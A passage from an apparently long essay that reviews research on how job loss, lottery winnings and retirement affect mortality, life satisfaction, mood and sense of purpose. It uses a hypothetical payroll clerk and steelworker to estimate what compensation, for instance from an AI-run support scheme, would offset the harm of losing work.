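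Unemployment can be bad for the people who suffer it even when the national death rate falls, as it often does during recessions. Sullivan and von Wachter explain that most workers keep their jobs in a recession. These workers may have more time for healthy activities and lose little lifetime income, while the minority who are displaced lose income for decades.

### Wives, women workers and repeated layoffs

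A man's job loss can also shorten his partner's life. *In Sickness and in Health* (Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, 2025) matched the records of Finnish couples and found 1,100 additional deaths for every 100,000 displaced men, about 60% among the men themselves and 40% among their spouses. An earlier version by Gathmann and colleagues reported 240 additional deaths per 100,000 displaced men after five years and 1,100 after twenty. They found little evidence that the wives were dying of bereavement, which is known to raise mortality. Displaced men and their partners both had more mental health problems than other couples.

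When a woman lost her job, neither she nor her partner became more likely to die. The men and women in the sample had very similar employment rates, so weaker ties to work do not explain this. Families lost more money when the man lost his job, which may be part of the explanation. Gathmann and colleagues also suspect that gender roles matter, but their evidence is mixed, since men in traditional couples, where the husband was the main earner, suffered less than men in other couples.

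*Job Loss, Unemployment Insurance, and Health* (Amorim, Britto and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in Brazil, where mass layoffs raised men's mortality by 54% in the first year and 23% on average but did not raise women's. However, *Alcohol related morbidity and mortality following involuntary job loss* (2015), a Swedish study, found more alcohol-related hospital stays and deaths among displaced workers of both sexes. Young and middle-aged women seldom die, so a study can easily miss a modest increase in their mortality. It would therefore be wrong to apply the Pennsylvanian figure to the payroll clerk or to assume that she faces no risk.

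Most of these studies count only one displacement per person, although some people lose several jobs. Yu, Kezios and colleagues (2025), in *Layoff experience in adulthood and all-cause mortality among US adults, 1979-2022*, counted each of 7,234 Americans' layoffs between 1979 and 2012, then recorded deaths over the next ten years. People laid off once had a death rate 23% higher than those never laid off, and people laid off two or more times had a rate 30% higher. The results did not differ significantly between men and women.

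The study appeared in the American Journal of Public Health in April 2026. Its estimates are too imprecise to show that layoffs have a particularly harmful cumulative effect, a possibility reported in Public Health Watch's *Layoffs, up 50% in U.S., linked to higher risk of early death*. The 95% confidence interval for one layoff runs from no increase to a 51% increase, and for two or more layoffs it runs from a 4% decrease to a 77% increase. The study counts ordinary layoffs as well as closures, so poor health could have led to some of the layoffs.

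### How much of the harm is lost money

If displaced workers die sooner only because they are poorer, an AI system that replaced the clerk's salary would remove the extra risk. Among the Pennsylvanian men Sullivan and von Wachter studied, 10% lower earnings was associated with about 5% higher mortality. Displacement cut long-run earnings by 15 to 20%. If the same pattern held, that would raise mortality by roughly 7.5 to 10%, which is 50 to 75% of the long-run effect they found. Less steady earnings could account for another 20 to 25%.

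This calculation assumes that low earnings cause all of the higher mortality associated with them. But men who earn less may differ in other ways, and poor health can reduce earnings, as Sullivan and von Wachter acknowledge. They also could not see who had lost health insurance, an obvious danger in the United States. Gathmann and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the extra male deaths in Finland to the fall in family resources. Money may have mattered less there because the state replaced more of the lost earnings. Finnish unemployment benefit paid about 60% of earnings for up to 500 days, then dropped to a much lower rate.

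*Mortality following unemployment in Canada, 1991–2001* found moderate excess mortality by American standards and suggested that income support and public health care had limited the increase. But Danish men's mortality rose in the first year after job loss by an amount within the range found in Pennsylvania, which suggests that generous benefits are not enough to prevent the harm.

The best evidence on unemployment insurance comes from a Brazilian rule that let workers who had claimed it after one layoff claim again only if the next layoff came at least 16 months later. Amorim and colleagues compared men laid off just before and just after the 16-month mark, who should be alike in other ways. Among men over 35, eligibility cut hospital admissions for injuries and other external causes by about 60%, from roughly 18 to 7 per 10,000 over a year. Most of the reduction came while the payments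 lasted. But eligible men also worked about 16% fewer months that year, so some may have avoided injury by spending less time at work or travelling to it. The researchers had no comparable result for deaths.

Lost income explains only part of the fall in satisfaction. In a German survey, *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day* (Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues, 2009) found an average life satisfaction of 7.11 among full-time employees and 4.58 among the long-term unemployed, a gap of 2.53 points. The employed group's households had €2,974 a month and the unemployed group's had €888. Based on the survey's estimate of how satisfaction rises with income, that difference accounts for roughly 0.7 points. A gap of 1.25 points remained after the researchers adjusted for income, health, education and other characteristics. Chan and colleagues likewise report that the damage goes beyond lost income,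 although in an Australian study they cite, financial strain was the strongest single predictor of well-being among the unemployed. Unemployed people can also become more satisfied when they reach pension age, even if their income stays the same.

### Dissatisfied, but in an average mood

Knabe and colleagues studied whether unemployed people also have worse days. In Berlin and Magdeburg, they interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 people who had been out of work for at least a year, and had each reconstruct the previous day as a diary of episodes. People rated four pleasant and four unpleasant feelings for each episode from 0 to 10. The researchers call the balance of pleasant over unpleasant ratings "net affect", and they weighted each episode by its length to score the whole day.

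The employed scored 4.23 and the unemployed 4.24. Looking at single activities helps explain how their scores can be nearly equal when their levels of satisfaction differ so much.

| Activity | Net affect, employed | Net affect, unemployed | Time per day, employed | Time per day, unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialising | 6.72 | 6.23 | 0 h 53 min | 1 h 42 min |
| Eating | 6.17 | 5.00 | 1 h 32 min | 1 h 48 min |
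| Watching television | 5.27 | 4.39 | 1 h 38 min | 2 h 37 min |
| Housework | 3.70 | 2.78 | 1 h 05 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Looking for work | 2.78 | 0.83 | 1 min | 34 min |
| Working | 2.72 | – | 5 h 57 min | – |

The unemployed enjoyed nearly every activity less than the employed did, and childcare was the only clear exception. Knabe and colleagues call this the saddening effect. But the employed spent about six hours a day, averaged over workdays and days off, on work, the activity they enjoyed least. The unemployed had those hours for other things, and the researchers call the result the time-composition effect.

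Suppose, in round numbers, that the clerk is awake for sixteen hours a day. While she has her job, she spends eight hours at work with a net affect of 2.7 and eight hours on other things at 5.7, so her average is 4.2. After she loses it, her net affect during those other things falls to 4.2, but they now fill all sixteen hours, so her average is still 4.2.

Knabe and colleagues separated the two effects by imagining that the employed kept their schedules but felt as the unemployed did during each activity. They left the ratings for work unchanged because the unemployed had no such ratings. This lowered the average by 0.45, from 4.23 to 3.78. Switching to the schedule of the unemployed then raised it by 0.46. As a check, they compared the groups on Sundays, when most employees are free to choose what they do. The employed were clearly ahead on Sundays, at 5.58 against 4.68, but slightly behind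 on weekdays, at 4.00 against 4.14.

The result does not depend much on how one measures mood. Employed people's strongest feeling was unpleasant for 15% of their waking time, compared with 17% for the unemployed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Time use, unemployment, and well-being*, Hoang and Knabe (2019) used later, nationally representative British survey data and again found that the unemployed were less satisfied with life and enjoyed most activities less. Averaged over the whole day, however, the unemployed enjoyed themselves more than the employed did.

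An American study by Krueger and Mueller found that unemployed people felt more sadness, stress and pain than employed people during similar activities, especially when looking for work or watching television. Knabe and colleagues also found the unemployed worse off during similar activities, so the apparent disagreement between the studies comes mainly from whether they count the hours that employed people spend at work. A hedonist has to count those hours, because they are part of the person's life.

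There are better reasons for doubt. Only about 15% of the unemployed people whom the interviewers approached took part, and the most miserable may have been especially likely to refuse. Everyone in the unemployed group had been out of work for at least a year, so the study doesn't cover the first weeks, when distress may be worse. It didn't follow anyone from a job into unemployment. A similar average mood can also hide a small number of people in great distress. Suicide rose among displaced Danish men, which suggests that some of them were suffering badly, but it is far too rare to show up in the average mood of 348 people.

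Knabe and colleagues suggest that people adapt their days to unemployment without lowering what they expect from life. The clerk may enjoy lunch with a friend, but when an interviewer asks about her life as a whole, she compares it with one in which she has a job. If so, her low answer reflects that comparison and is not a mistake about her mood.

So an AI system that monitored only the clerk's average mood could easily underestimate the harm of losing her job. Asking about her life satisfaction would probably reveal it. Job loss is therefore good evidence against relying on mood alone, but it does not show that reported satisfaction leaves out the value of purpose or agency, because much of what people lose besides money already seems to affect the satisfaction they report.

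### After people find new work

Finding a new job quickly may not fully undo the harm of unemployment. Many researchers have found "scarring", meaning that people who were once unemployed remain less satisfied or in worse mental health after they return to work. According to Chan and colleagues, the effect may be particularly severe for people who were unemployed when young. A recent American study that used updated methods challenged the existence of scarring, but a later German study used the same methods and still found harm at least five years after re-employment.

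Because these two studies reach opposite conclusions, it is too early to say that scarring is universal or that earlier researchers were wrong to report it. The effect may differ between countries. It is also hard to measure, because people who become unemployed may have been less satisfied to begin with, and because some return to worse jobs. A clerk who now earns less for duller work may be unhappy because of the new job rather than the months of unemployment.

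The mortality data contain some evidence on the same point. Sullivan and von Wachter looked separately at men who had earnings in every year from 1980 to 1986, which excludes those who were out of work for long. Among these men, displacement was still associated with 7 to 9% higher mortality, compared with 10 to 15% in the wider sample over the same years. Returning to work therefore did not remove the added risk, although many of these men were earning less than before.

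### Lower ratings and lost years

We can add the two kinds of harm by measuring both in satisfaction-years, which are average satisfaction multiplied by years lived. Suppose a Pennsylvania steelworker loses his job at 40, and would otherwise have lived another 35 years at a satisfaction of 7, or 245 satisfaction-years. He is out of work for two years and rates his life 2 points lower during that time, a drop between the two German estimates. After he finds a job, his satisfaction stays 0.3 points below its old level for five years. The mortality estimate implies that he also loses about 1.25 years of life.

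| Source of the loss | Calculation | Satisfaction-years lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rating while unemployed | 2 years × 2 points | 4.0 |
| Lower rating after re-employment | 5 years × 0.3 points | 1.5 |
| Earlier death | 1.25 years × 7 points | 8.75 |
| Total | | 14.25 |

On these assumptions, he loses about 6% of his remaining satisfaction-years. More than half of that loss comes from dying earlier, which no survey of his satisfaction would record.

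The balance depends on the assumptions. If he never finds another job and stays 2 points lower for ten years, the loss through lower ratings is 20, more than twice the loss through earlier death. If the neutral point is 2 instead of 0, he loses 5 points for each lost year instead of 7, and the loss through earlier death is 6.25, not much more than the 5.5 lost through lower ratings in the table. None of these sums includes his wife, although about two in five of the extra deaths in the Finnish couples were among spouses.

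## What a windfall does to satisfaction, mood, health and work

Money is the obvious compensation for someone like the steelworker, and an AI system that runs a support scheme could easily pay it out. How much it would help depends on what money does for people who receive it without earning it. Lotteries are useful evidence because luck decides who gets the money. Comparing rich people with poor ones can't show what money does, because healthier or more cheerful people may earn more in the first place.

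### Turning a lottery into an experiment

People who buy more lottery tickets win more often, and they may differ from other people in wealth or temperament, so researchers can't simply compare winners with everyone else. *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2018) instead compares people in two Swedish lotteries who had the same chance of winning the same prizes.

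Kombi is a monthly subscription lottery that raises money for the Social Democratic Party. The researchers matched each big winner with four subscribers of the same sex and birth year who held the same number of tickets that month but did not win. Triss is a scratch-card lottery in which some winners go on a morning television show and draw again to determine their prize. Some draw a lump sum of $7,000 to $700,000, and others a monthly income of $1,400 to $7,000 for 10 to 50 years. People who drew for the same type of prize in the same year, from the same mix of tickets, had identical chances, so their prizes differed only by luck.

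The researchers then estimated an equation that amounts to

answer = group level + effect × prize + personal characteristics + chance.

The group level removes all differences between groups of players, so the estimated effect comes only from comparing people who had equal chances. Including personal characteristics, such as age and earlier income, only makes the estimate more precise.

### From 22 winners to 3,362 responses

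The best-known lottery study is much smaller. In 1978, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 major winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas, whom they found through phone books. The winners were not significantly happier, and many people have since cited the study as evidence that we adapt to good fortune.

But 22 winners are too few to support that conclusion. Lindqvist and colleagues converted the result to an effect of 0.014 SD per $100,000, with a standard error of 0.025. At the average prize of $1.18 million, that makes the winners about 0.17 SD happier, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 SD less happy to 0.7 SD happier. The study is therefore compatible with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect.

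Several later studies found that winning greatly improved mental health, but their estimates were even less precise once converted to the same units. When studies are that imprecise, only very large estimates are statistically significant, so the significant results tend to be exaggerated. A Dutch study found slightly lower happiness six months after a win, though the difference could easily be due to chance. *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction*, which used German data, found that wins raised life satisfaction, especially big ones.

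Lindqvist and colleagues had far more data. In 2016 Sweden's statistics office sent questionnaires to people who had played between 5 and 22 years earlier, and 69% responded. The covering letter did not mention lotteries, so that winners would not answer with their prizes in mind. The sample has 3,362 responses from 3,344 people, because a few had won more than once or played in both lotteries. Before seeing any answers, the researchers publicly archived a plan that fixed their four main outcomes and method of analysis, so they could not try many analyses and report the most striking one. They also checked that people with bigger prizes were no more or less likely to respond.

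| Outcome | Scale | Effect of $100,000, in SD | Effect in points | Clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0 to 10 | 0.037 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0 to 10 | 0.016 | 0.03 | No |
| Mental health | 12 to 48 | 0.013 | 0.07 | No |
| Satisfaction with finances | 1 to 6 | 0.067 | 0.09 | Yes |

These figures are from the 2018 working paper. The published version, *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020), also reports a lasting rise in life satisfaction and significantly smaller effects on happiness and mental health.

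The effects are small. A $100,000 prize raised life satisfaction by less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The effects on happiness and mental health may not be zero, since the data are compatible with an effect of up to about 0.04 SD on each. But the data rule out an effect on happiness as large as the one on life satisfaction, even though the two measures correlated at 0.86. Such a small difference was detectable because the same people answered both questions, which cancels out much of the random variation between people.

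### What the money changes

Like unemployment, a windfall seems to affect satisfaction more than mood. The evidence on mood is weaker than it is for unemployment, because nobody asked the lottery players to keep a diary of their feelings. The happiness question began "All things considered", which encourages people to judge their life as a whole. The mental health questionnaire is a closer measure of mood, because it covered how often people had had various good and bad feelings over the past two weeks.

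In *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, from the Swedish Institute for Social Research, Lindqvist suggests that people judge their happiness largely by how they feel at the moment, while satisfaction may depend more on having what they think they can demand of life. If so, a winner can be right that her life now meets her standards better, even if her days are not noticeably more pleasant.

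Most of the gain in life satisfaction seems to come from feeling better about money. When the researchers adjusted for satisfaction with finances, the effect of a prize on life satisfaction fell by 73%. Winners were not detectably more satisfied with their health, friends, relatives, homes or neighbourhoods, though they may have been slightly more satisfied with their spare time. The 73% is only a rough estimate, because both ratings came from the same survey, and people who are content with their lives for other reasons may also rate their finances more generously.

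The gain did not fade, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people adapt completely to money. Among people who had won at least 11 years before the survey, $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.058 SD, somewhat more than in the whole sample. Early and late winners may differ in other ways, so the larger estimate doesn't show that the benefit grows. The survey also didn't cover the first five years after each win, when an initial thrill might have faded.

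Earlier work on the same lotteries found that winners spent the money gradually and often put part of it into low-risk bonds, which helps explain why the effect lasted. To compare prizes with ordinary income, Lindqvist and colleagues treated $100,000 as an extra $5,996 a year for twenty years. On that basis, the prizes raised life satisfaction about as much as one would expect from comparing richer and poorer Swedes, but raised happiness and mental health by only about a third of the expected amount. Much of the link between income and happiness may therefore have other causes, such as happier people earning more.

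### Health and length of life

Richer people live longer, but winning a lottery does not seem to lengthen life. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2016), in *Wealth, Health, and Child Development*, linked 439,234 observations of Swedish lottery players to official records of deaths, hospital stays and prescriptions. In the general population, an extra million kronor of wealth (about $140,000) is associated with a 2.8 percentage point lower risk of dying within ten years, or 2.1 points after adjusting for earlier health, income and education. Winning a million kronor had no detectable effect on lottery players' risk of dying, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect one sixth as large as the difference between richer and poorer people.

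Winners were also no less likely to go to hospital. They may have bought slightly fewer drugs for anxiety and sleep problems, which would fit a small improvement in mental health. *Association Between Lottery Prize Size and Self-reported Health Habits* (Östling, Cesarini and Lindqvist, 2020) used the later survey to look for changes that official records might miss. Winners did not rate their health detectably better, and they did not smoke, drink, exercise or eat differently. The results rule out an improvement of more than 0.05 SD per $100,000 in each of these outcomes.

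The Swedish results give reason to doubt the estimate that lower earnings explain half or more of the long-run rise in mortality among displaced men in Pennsylvania, but they don't refute it. Sweden provides public health care and a strong safety net, and the average player was 58 or 59 years old. Losing money, and no longer being able to pay a mortgage, for example, may also do more harm than gaining money does good.

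### Winners who keep their jobs

Chan and colleagues report that 85 to 89% of winners kept working across several American and Swedish studies. In one of the American studies, the average prize was $7.2 million in 2026 dollars, and those who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million. People were more likely to keep working if work was central to their identity or their job was psychologically rewarding, and older winners were more likely to retire.

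However, many winners who keep their jobs work less. *Gambling Windfall Decisions* (Furaker and Hedenus, 2009) found that fewer than 12% of Swedish winners quit, while about 24% took unpaid full-time leave and 16% cut their hours. Some made more than one of these changes, and 62% made none. People with bigger prizes were more likely to take leave or shorten their hours.

In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues measured how lottery prizes affected work, using tax records and employers' reports for about 200,000 players of working age. A prize of a million kronor reduced annual earnings by 5.5% of the average, the working week by 1.3 hours, and the share of people in work by about 2 percentage points. Earnings fell almost at once and stayed lower for at least ten years. Over a working life, the average winner gave up about 9 kronor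 of after-tax income for every 100 kronor won. Winners' spouses also worked a little less.

Many winners couldn't afford to stop working, so their decisions to stay are only partial evidence for Chan and colleagues' view that work has value beyond the pay. Chan and colleagues put the average prize in the Swedish study of winners' jobs at just under $400,000. Spread over twenty years at the rate Lindqvist and colleagues used, that is about $24,000 a year, roughly half the typical disposable income of the households they surveyed. With that much extra income, a forty-year-old with a mortgage might still keep a job she finds worthless.

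That explanation doesn't work for people who won several million dollars, although a few enormous prizes can raise an average above what most winners received. Even very rich winners may stay in their jobs for reasons other than the value of the work itself. They may worry that the money will run out or that their neighbours will think them idle, and in the United States they may want to keep their employer's health insurance. If a winner stays because she enjoys her colleagues' company, work is a means to her welfare, and she might get the same benefit from joining a choir.

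Whether a winner's decision to keep working shows that work is good for her also depends on the theory of welfare. A desire theorist can count it as fairly direct evidence, since a winner who could leave but stays presumably wants to stay, at least on balance. A hedonist would want to know whether her days would have been less pleasant if she had left. Comparing winners who quit with those who stayed doesn't answer that, because the two groups probably differed to begin with. Researchers would need cases in which something other than the winners' own preferences determined who stopped working.

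Cesarini and colleagues found no sign that winners were more likely to change occupation, industry or employer, and winners' income from self-employment fell. Most of them worked somewhat less in the same job. I think this is the most telling result, because if people mostly lacked the money to pursue work they found more worthwhile, we might expect some winners to change careers or start a business. The prizes may have been too small to pay for a new career, or the winners may have been content with the work they had.

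### Guaranteed income

A lottery prize usually arrives all at once, whereas a support scheme would more likely pay monthly. Some Triss winners received monthly payments, but Lindqvist and colleagues found clear gains in satisfaction only among lump-sum winners. That is weak evidence against monthly payments, because the sample included only 378 responses from monthly winners and the researchers made 20 such subgroup comparisons. One would expect about one of the 20 to look significant by chance.

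In the largest recent American trial of guaranteed income, researchers randomly chose 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payments reduced the share of people in work by 2 percentage points and working time by 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the quality of their jobs did not improve.

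Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, studied the same people. The payments reduced stress and improved mental health in the first year, but these benefits had disappeared by the second. The researchers found no improvement in physical health, even in blood tests.

A German trial had more encouraging results. It paid €1,200 a month for three years to just over 100 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone. According to findings reported in 2025, recipients worked about as much as the comparison group, had better mental health and were more satisfied with their lives.

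The two trials differ too much for the German results to overturn the American ones. The German group was far smaller, so its estimates are less precise, and its members were not particularly poor. Participants in both trials also knew the payments would end after three years, which gave them good reason to keep their jobs, so people might work considerably less if the income were permanent. Still, the American recipients cut their hours by about as much as Swedes who won a million kronor, a prize worth roughly $8,400 a year over twenty years.

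In poorer countries, the same amount of money buys much more. Lindqvist and colleagues cite trials in Kenya and Malawi in which cash grants raised people's well-being in the short run, though a study in Ecuador found no such gain.

### What prize would make up for unemployment?

We can try to use the lottery results to put a price on unemployment. In Knabe and colleagues' German survey, the adjusted gap in life satisfaction between full-time employees and the long-term unemployed was 1.25 points. The SD of life satisfaction in the Swedish lottery survey was 1.93 points, so the gap is 1.25 ÷ 1.93 = 0.65 SD. Then

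prize = 0.65 ÷ 0.037 × $100,000 ≈ $1.75 million.

This would be on top of replacing the lost income, since the gap already accounts for income. But other reasonable assumptions give very different figures.

| Assumption | Prize needed |
|---|---|
| Every $100,000 adds 0.037 SD | $1.75 million |
| The same, at the top of the confidence interval for the effect of money | About $1 million |
| The same, at the bottom of that interval | Almost $7 million |
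| Satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income | About $3.6 million |
| Unemployment lasts two years, and the prize raises satisfaction for twenty | $175,000 |

The straight-line assumption is doubtful. Most of the information in the Swedish study came from prizes between $100,000 and $800,000, and only eight responses came from winners of more than $1 million. People also probably gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer. If satisfaction depends on the logarithm of income, as economists often assume, a given percentage increase in income adds the same amount of satisfaction at any income. Lindqvist and colleagues estimate that multiplying income by about 2.7 (one unit on the natural logarithmic scale) raises life satisfaction by 0.377 SD. To gain 0.65 SD, a household with $47,000 a year would need about 5.6 times its income, or an extra $215,000 a year. A prize would have to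 be about $3.6 million to pay this for twenty years.

Duration matters even more, because the first four rows of the table compare a permanent gain with a permanent loss, and many people find new work. Suppose the clerk is out of work for two years and then recovers fully. She loses 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 satisfaction-years. A prize of $100,000 raises satisfaction by about 0.07 points, or 1.4 satisfaction-years over twenty years, so about $175,000 would make up for her loss. She would need more if her satisfaction stayed lower after she found work.

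The calculation combines German survey answers with Swedish ones, and the two groups may use the scale differently. It also applies an effect found among people who gained money to people who lost their jobs. An unemployed person who feels useless at home may get less from an extra $100,000 than a lottery winner with a job, or may get more because the money ends a fear of eviction. We can't tell which from the lottery data, because every prize is a gain.

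If an AI system paid the clerk the amount this calculation gives, the money would at best bring her satisfaction score back to where it was. It would probably do less for her mood, since the prizes raised happiness by less than half as much as life satisfaction. If losing her job shortened her life, the Swedish results give little reason to think the money would lengthen it again.

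## What retirement does to satisfaction, health and mental ability

Retirement ends paid work and usually lowers income, yet most people are about as satisfied with their lives afterwards as before. Judged by satisfaction alone, the payroll clerk would seem to lose very little by stopping at the usual age. Any harm would have to appear in death records, memory tests or answers about purpose, where researchers have found some, although the findings conflict.

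### Why retirees and workers are hard to compare

*Trends in mortality by labour market position around retirement ages* compared death rates among people aged 45 to 64 with and without work. In the early 2000s, Finnish men without work died at 3.8 times the rate of men with work. In Turin the ratio was 1.6. As with job loss, illness often precedes leaving work. *The prognosis for individuals on disability retirement* found that men on disability pensions died at 3.4 times the rate of other men of similar age, education and smoking habits. For women the ratio was 2.8.

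People who choose to retire early also differ from those who keep working. Shiri, Poutanen and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors for voluntary early old-age retirement in middle-aged workers*, combined 23 studies covering more than two million people. Workers in physically demanding jobs were 29% more likely to retire early at any given time. The figure was 14% for those with little control over their work and 10% for those who were overweight. Any of these factors could shorten a person's life whether or not they retired.

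Pension rules offer a way round this. Many people retire in the month they first qualify for a pension, but their health doesn't suddenly change on that birthday. If deaths jump at the qualifying age, retirement is the likely cause. Only some people retire because of the rule, so researchers divide:

effect on those who retire because of the rule = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in the share retired.

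If the share of people who are retired jumps by 10 percentage points at the birthday and the death rate jumps by 1%, retirement raises the death rate of those who retired because of the rule by about 10%. This calculation assumes that the birthday affects deaths only through retirement. It doesn't measure the effect on people who would have retired, or kept working, regardless of the rule.

### More deaths at 62

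Americans can first draw a Social Security pension at 62. The economists Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore used this rule to study how retirement affects mortality, in work that the National Bureau of Economic Research summarises in *The Mortality Effects of Retirement* (2018). They had exact dates of birth and death for more than 1.5 million people who died close to their 62nd birthdays between 1979 and 2012. Men's mortality rose by about 2% at 62. Over the whole period, this amounts to 11,000 additional deaths among men in the year after their 62nd birthday, or roughly 320 for each year studied. The estimate for women was smaller and too imprecise to show whether retirement harms them.

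According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, about a tenth of male workers retire in the month they turn 62. If the 2% increase in mortality occurs entirely among these men, their own mortality rises by 20% (2% ÷ 0.10). If 15 in 1,000 men of this age would otherwise die within a year, that means 3 extra deaths per 1,000 new retirees, about as many as among the displaced men in Pennsylvania in the first year after displacement.

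Fitzpatrick and Moore have several reasons for thinking that leaving work caused the rise in mortality. Mortality rose most among unmarried men and men without a high school diploma, and these groups also left work in the greatest numbers at 62. Men and women claim the pension at the same rate, so if claiming it were the cause, women's mortality should have risen as much as men's. Health insurance coverage and income don't change sharply at 62. The researchers also found no jump in mortality at other birthdays, or at 62 in the years when pensions started at 65.

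Lost income could still be part of the explanation. Average income can stay level at 62 even if men who stop working lose money, because others gain by drawing a pension on top of their wages. Men without a diploma may also be in worse health and so more easily harmed by any change.

Traffic accidents, lung cancer and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease account for nearly half of the increase among men. Lung tumours take years to grow, so retirement can't have caused the cancer of a man who died within months of retiring. But other researchers have found that smoking increases at 62, which could hasten the death of someone already ill. Such a man might lose months of life, far less than the decades that someone killed in a car crash might lose. Fitzpatrick and Moore could not tell whether the higher mortality persists or grows in later years.

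### Why other studies find a benefit

The Swedish study *Impact of late and prolonged working life on subjective health* lists earlier research, much of it based on pension rules, with mixed results. Bloemen and colleagues found that early retirement lowered mortality in the Netherlands. Coe and Lindeboom found that it improved American men's health in the short run but had no effect in the long run. Calvo and colleagues, who used the same American survey as Coe and Lindeboom, found that early retirement worsened self-reported health. An Australian study of women found that retirement improved objective measures of health but not the women's own ratings, a reminder that self-reports can miss gains as well as losses.

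*Does the time spent in retirement improve health?* reports that recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have found mixed results on how retirement affects depression, heart disease and general health. It suggests this may be because the underlying studies use different methods and define retirement and health differently.

The type of job probably matters too. Retiring from heavy or closely supervised work relieves strain, but people who leave comfortable jobs may mostly lose company and routine. The American mortality data don't fully fit this pattern, because deaths rose most among the men with the least schooling, who presumably had many of the hardest jobs. Some of these men may have benefited from less strain, while others may have died because they smoked or drove more.

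Pension rules also differ between countries, so they lead different people to retire. An American who retires at 62 gets only about 80% of his full pension, and a worker who leaves under a more generous scheme may have less to worry about. Studies also cover different lengths of time, which can explain some of the remaining disagreement. A count of deaths just after a birthday includes accidents and hastened deaths, but misses the benefit of ten years without heavy lifting, so a short-run rise in American deaths is compatible with better health later. But researchers using the same American survey have reached opposite conclusions, so differences between countries can't be the whole explanation.

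### Most retirees stay about as satisfied as they were

Chan and colleagues report that over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. They also describe a 2007 study by the psychologist Mo Wang, which tracked people's well-being through retirement. Well-being changed very little for about 70% of retirees, fell and then recovered for about 25%, and improved steadily for about 5%, often people leaving stressful or unhappy jobs.

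But Wang's samples included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring. Suppose 15 of every 100 new retirees die within eight years, and five of those 15 were getting steadily less happy. The study would miss those five, a group about as large as the one that improved. Some of them would have been unhappy because they were dying, so even a complete sample would not show that retirement caused their unhappiness.

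Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, found similar stability in Germany. They compared the last answer that 2,115 people gave while in work with their first answer as retirees. Average life satisfaction was 7.17 before and 7.16 after. But 31% of people gave a higher answer and 31% a lower one, while 38% gave the same answer, although some of this change is normal variation from year to year. People forced out of work by illness or an employer tend to fare worse than these averages.

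### Memory and reasoning

In *Mental Retirement* (2010), which Chan and colleagues cite, Rohwedder and Willis used differences in pension policy between countries to study how retirement affects mental ability, and concluded that retiring early causes a significant decline. The usual explanation, "use it or lose it", is that mental ability declines when people use it less. The clerk has to remember deadlines, learn new software and find out why two columns don't agree while she is working, but she may not have to do anything similar at home.

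Comparisons between countries can mislead because countries differ in more than their pension ages. If older people in countries with early retirement also had less schooling, they would do worse on memory tests, and researchers who didn't allow for schooling would wrongly attribute the difference to retirement. Studies within a single country largely avoid this problem, and Chan and colleagues cite one from the United States and one from Britain that support the original finding. The British study followed civil servants, so its results may not apply to people who leave repetitive manual work. Another study found a larger decline in men than in women.

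Chan and colleagues call the causal link "established". That seems a little too confident, because results on retirement and physical health often depend on the method. Word recall tests also measure only part of mental ability, and a slightly lower score may not make anyone worse at running a household or following a novel.

If the decline is real, life satisfaction is a poor way to detect it. Memory fades gradually, and the clerk may compare herself with friends of her own age whose memories are fading too. A hedonist would count the decline as a loss only if it made the clerk's days less pleasant, but someone who considers knowledge or understanding good in itself would count it as a loss even if the clerk never noticed.

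### Purpose falls on average but rises for some

Retired people report a somewhat weaker sense of purpose than working people. Best and Hill (2020), in *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*, surveyed 558 people in Hawaii and found this difference among the fully retired, but the partly retired reported as much purpose as workers. But people may retire because they have already lost interest in what they do, or because illness or bereavement has left them with less to aim for.

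In *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021) tried to separate these explanations using a survey in which 8,113 Americans rated statements such as "I have a sense of direction and purpose in life" from 1 to 6. They got different answers with different methods.

| Comparison | Difference in sense of purpose after retirement, in SD |
|---|---|
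| Retirees with workers, allowing for age | −0.21 |
| The same people before and after retiring | −0.08 |
| People who retired because they reached a Social Security age | +0.29 |

The fall of 0.08 SD is only about 0.07 points on the six-point scale. The rise of 0.29 SD is about a quarter of a point, but it is much less certain (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.54 SD). The rise was larger in the first four years of retirement, and the estimate for the next four could easily be due to chance.

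The last row is the best guide to what retirement itself does, but it covers only people who retired because of the pension rules. Those who retired at 62 for this reason were 44% less likely than the whole sample to have been highly satisfied with their jobs, 36% less likely to have a college degree and 48% less likely to have above-average earnings. Yemiscigil and colleagues conclude that people like these account for the gain in purpose. Their evidence is indirect, because they worked out who had responded to the rules but did not show that purpose rose more in this group than it would have in others. A surgeon who loves her work might well lose purpose by retiring, and these results don't rule that out.

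Fitzpatrick and Moore also used the pension age of 62 and found the largest rise in deaths among men without a high school diploma. Retiring at that age may therefore give less-educated Americans a stronger sense of purpose but also make some of the men die sooner. The two studies followed different people, but together they give reason to doubt that whatever increases people's sense of purpose also helps them live longer.

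### Unemployed people who become retired

Hetschko and colleagues also followed 696 Germans who had been unemployed for at least two years when they retired. Because they were already out of work, retiring presumably changed their daily routines very little. Yet their average life satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47 and stayed near the higher level in later years.

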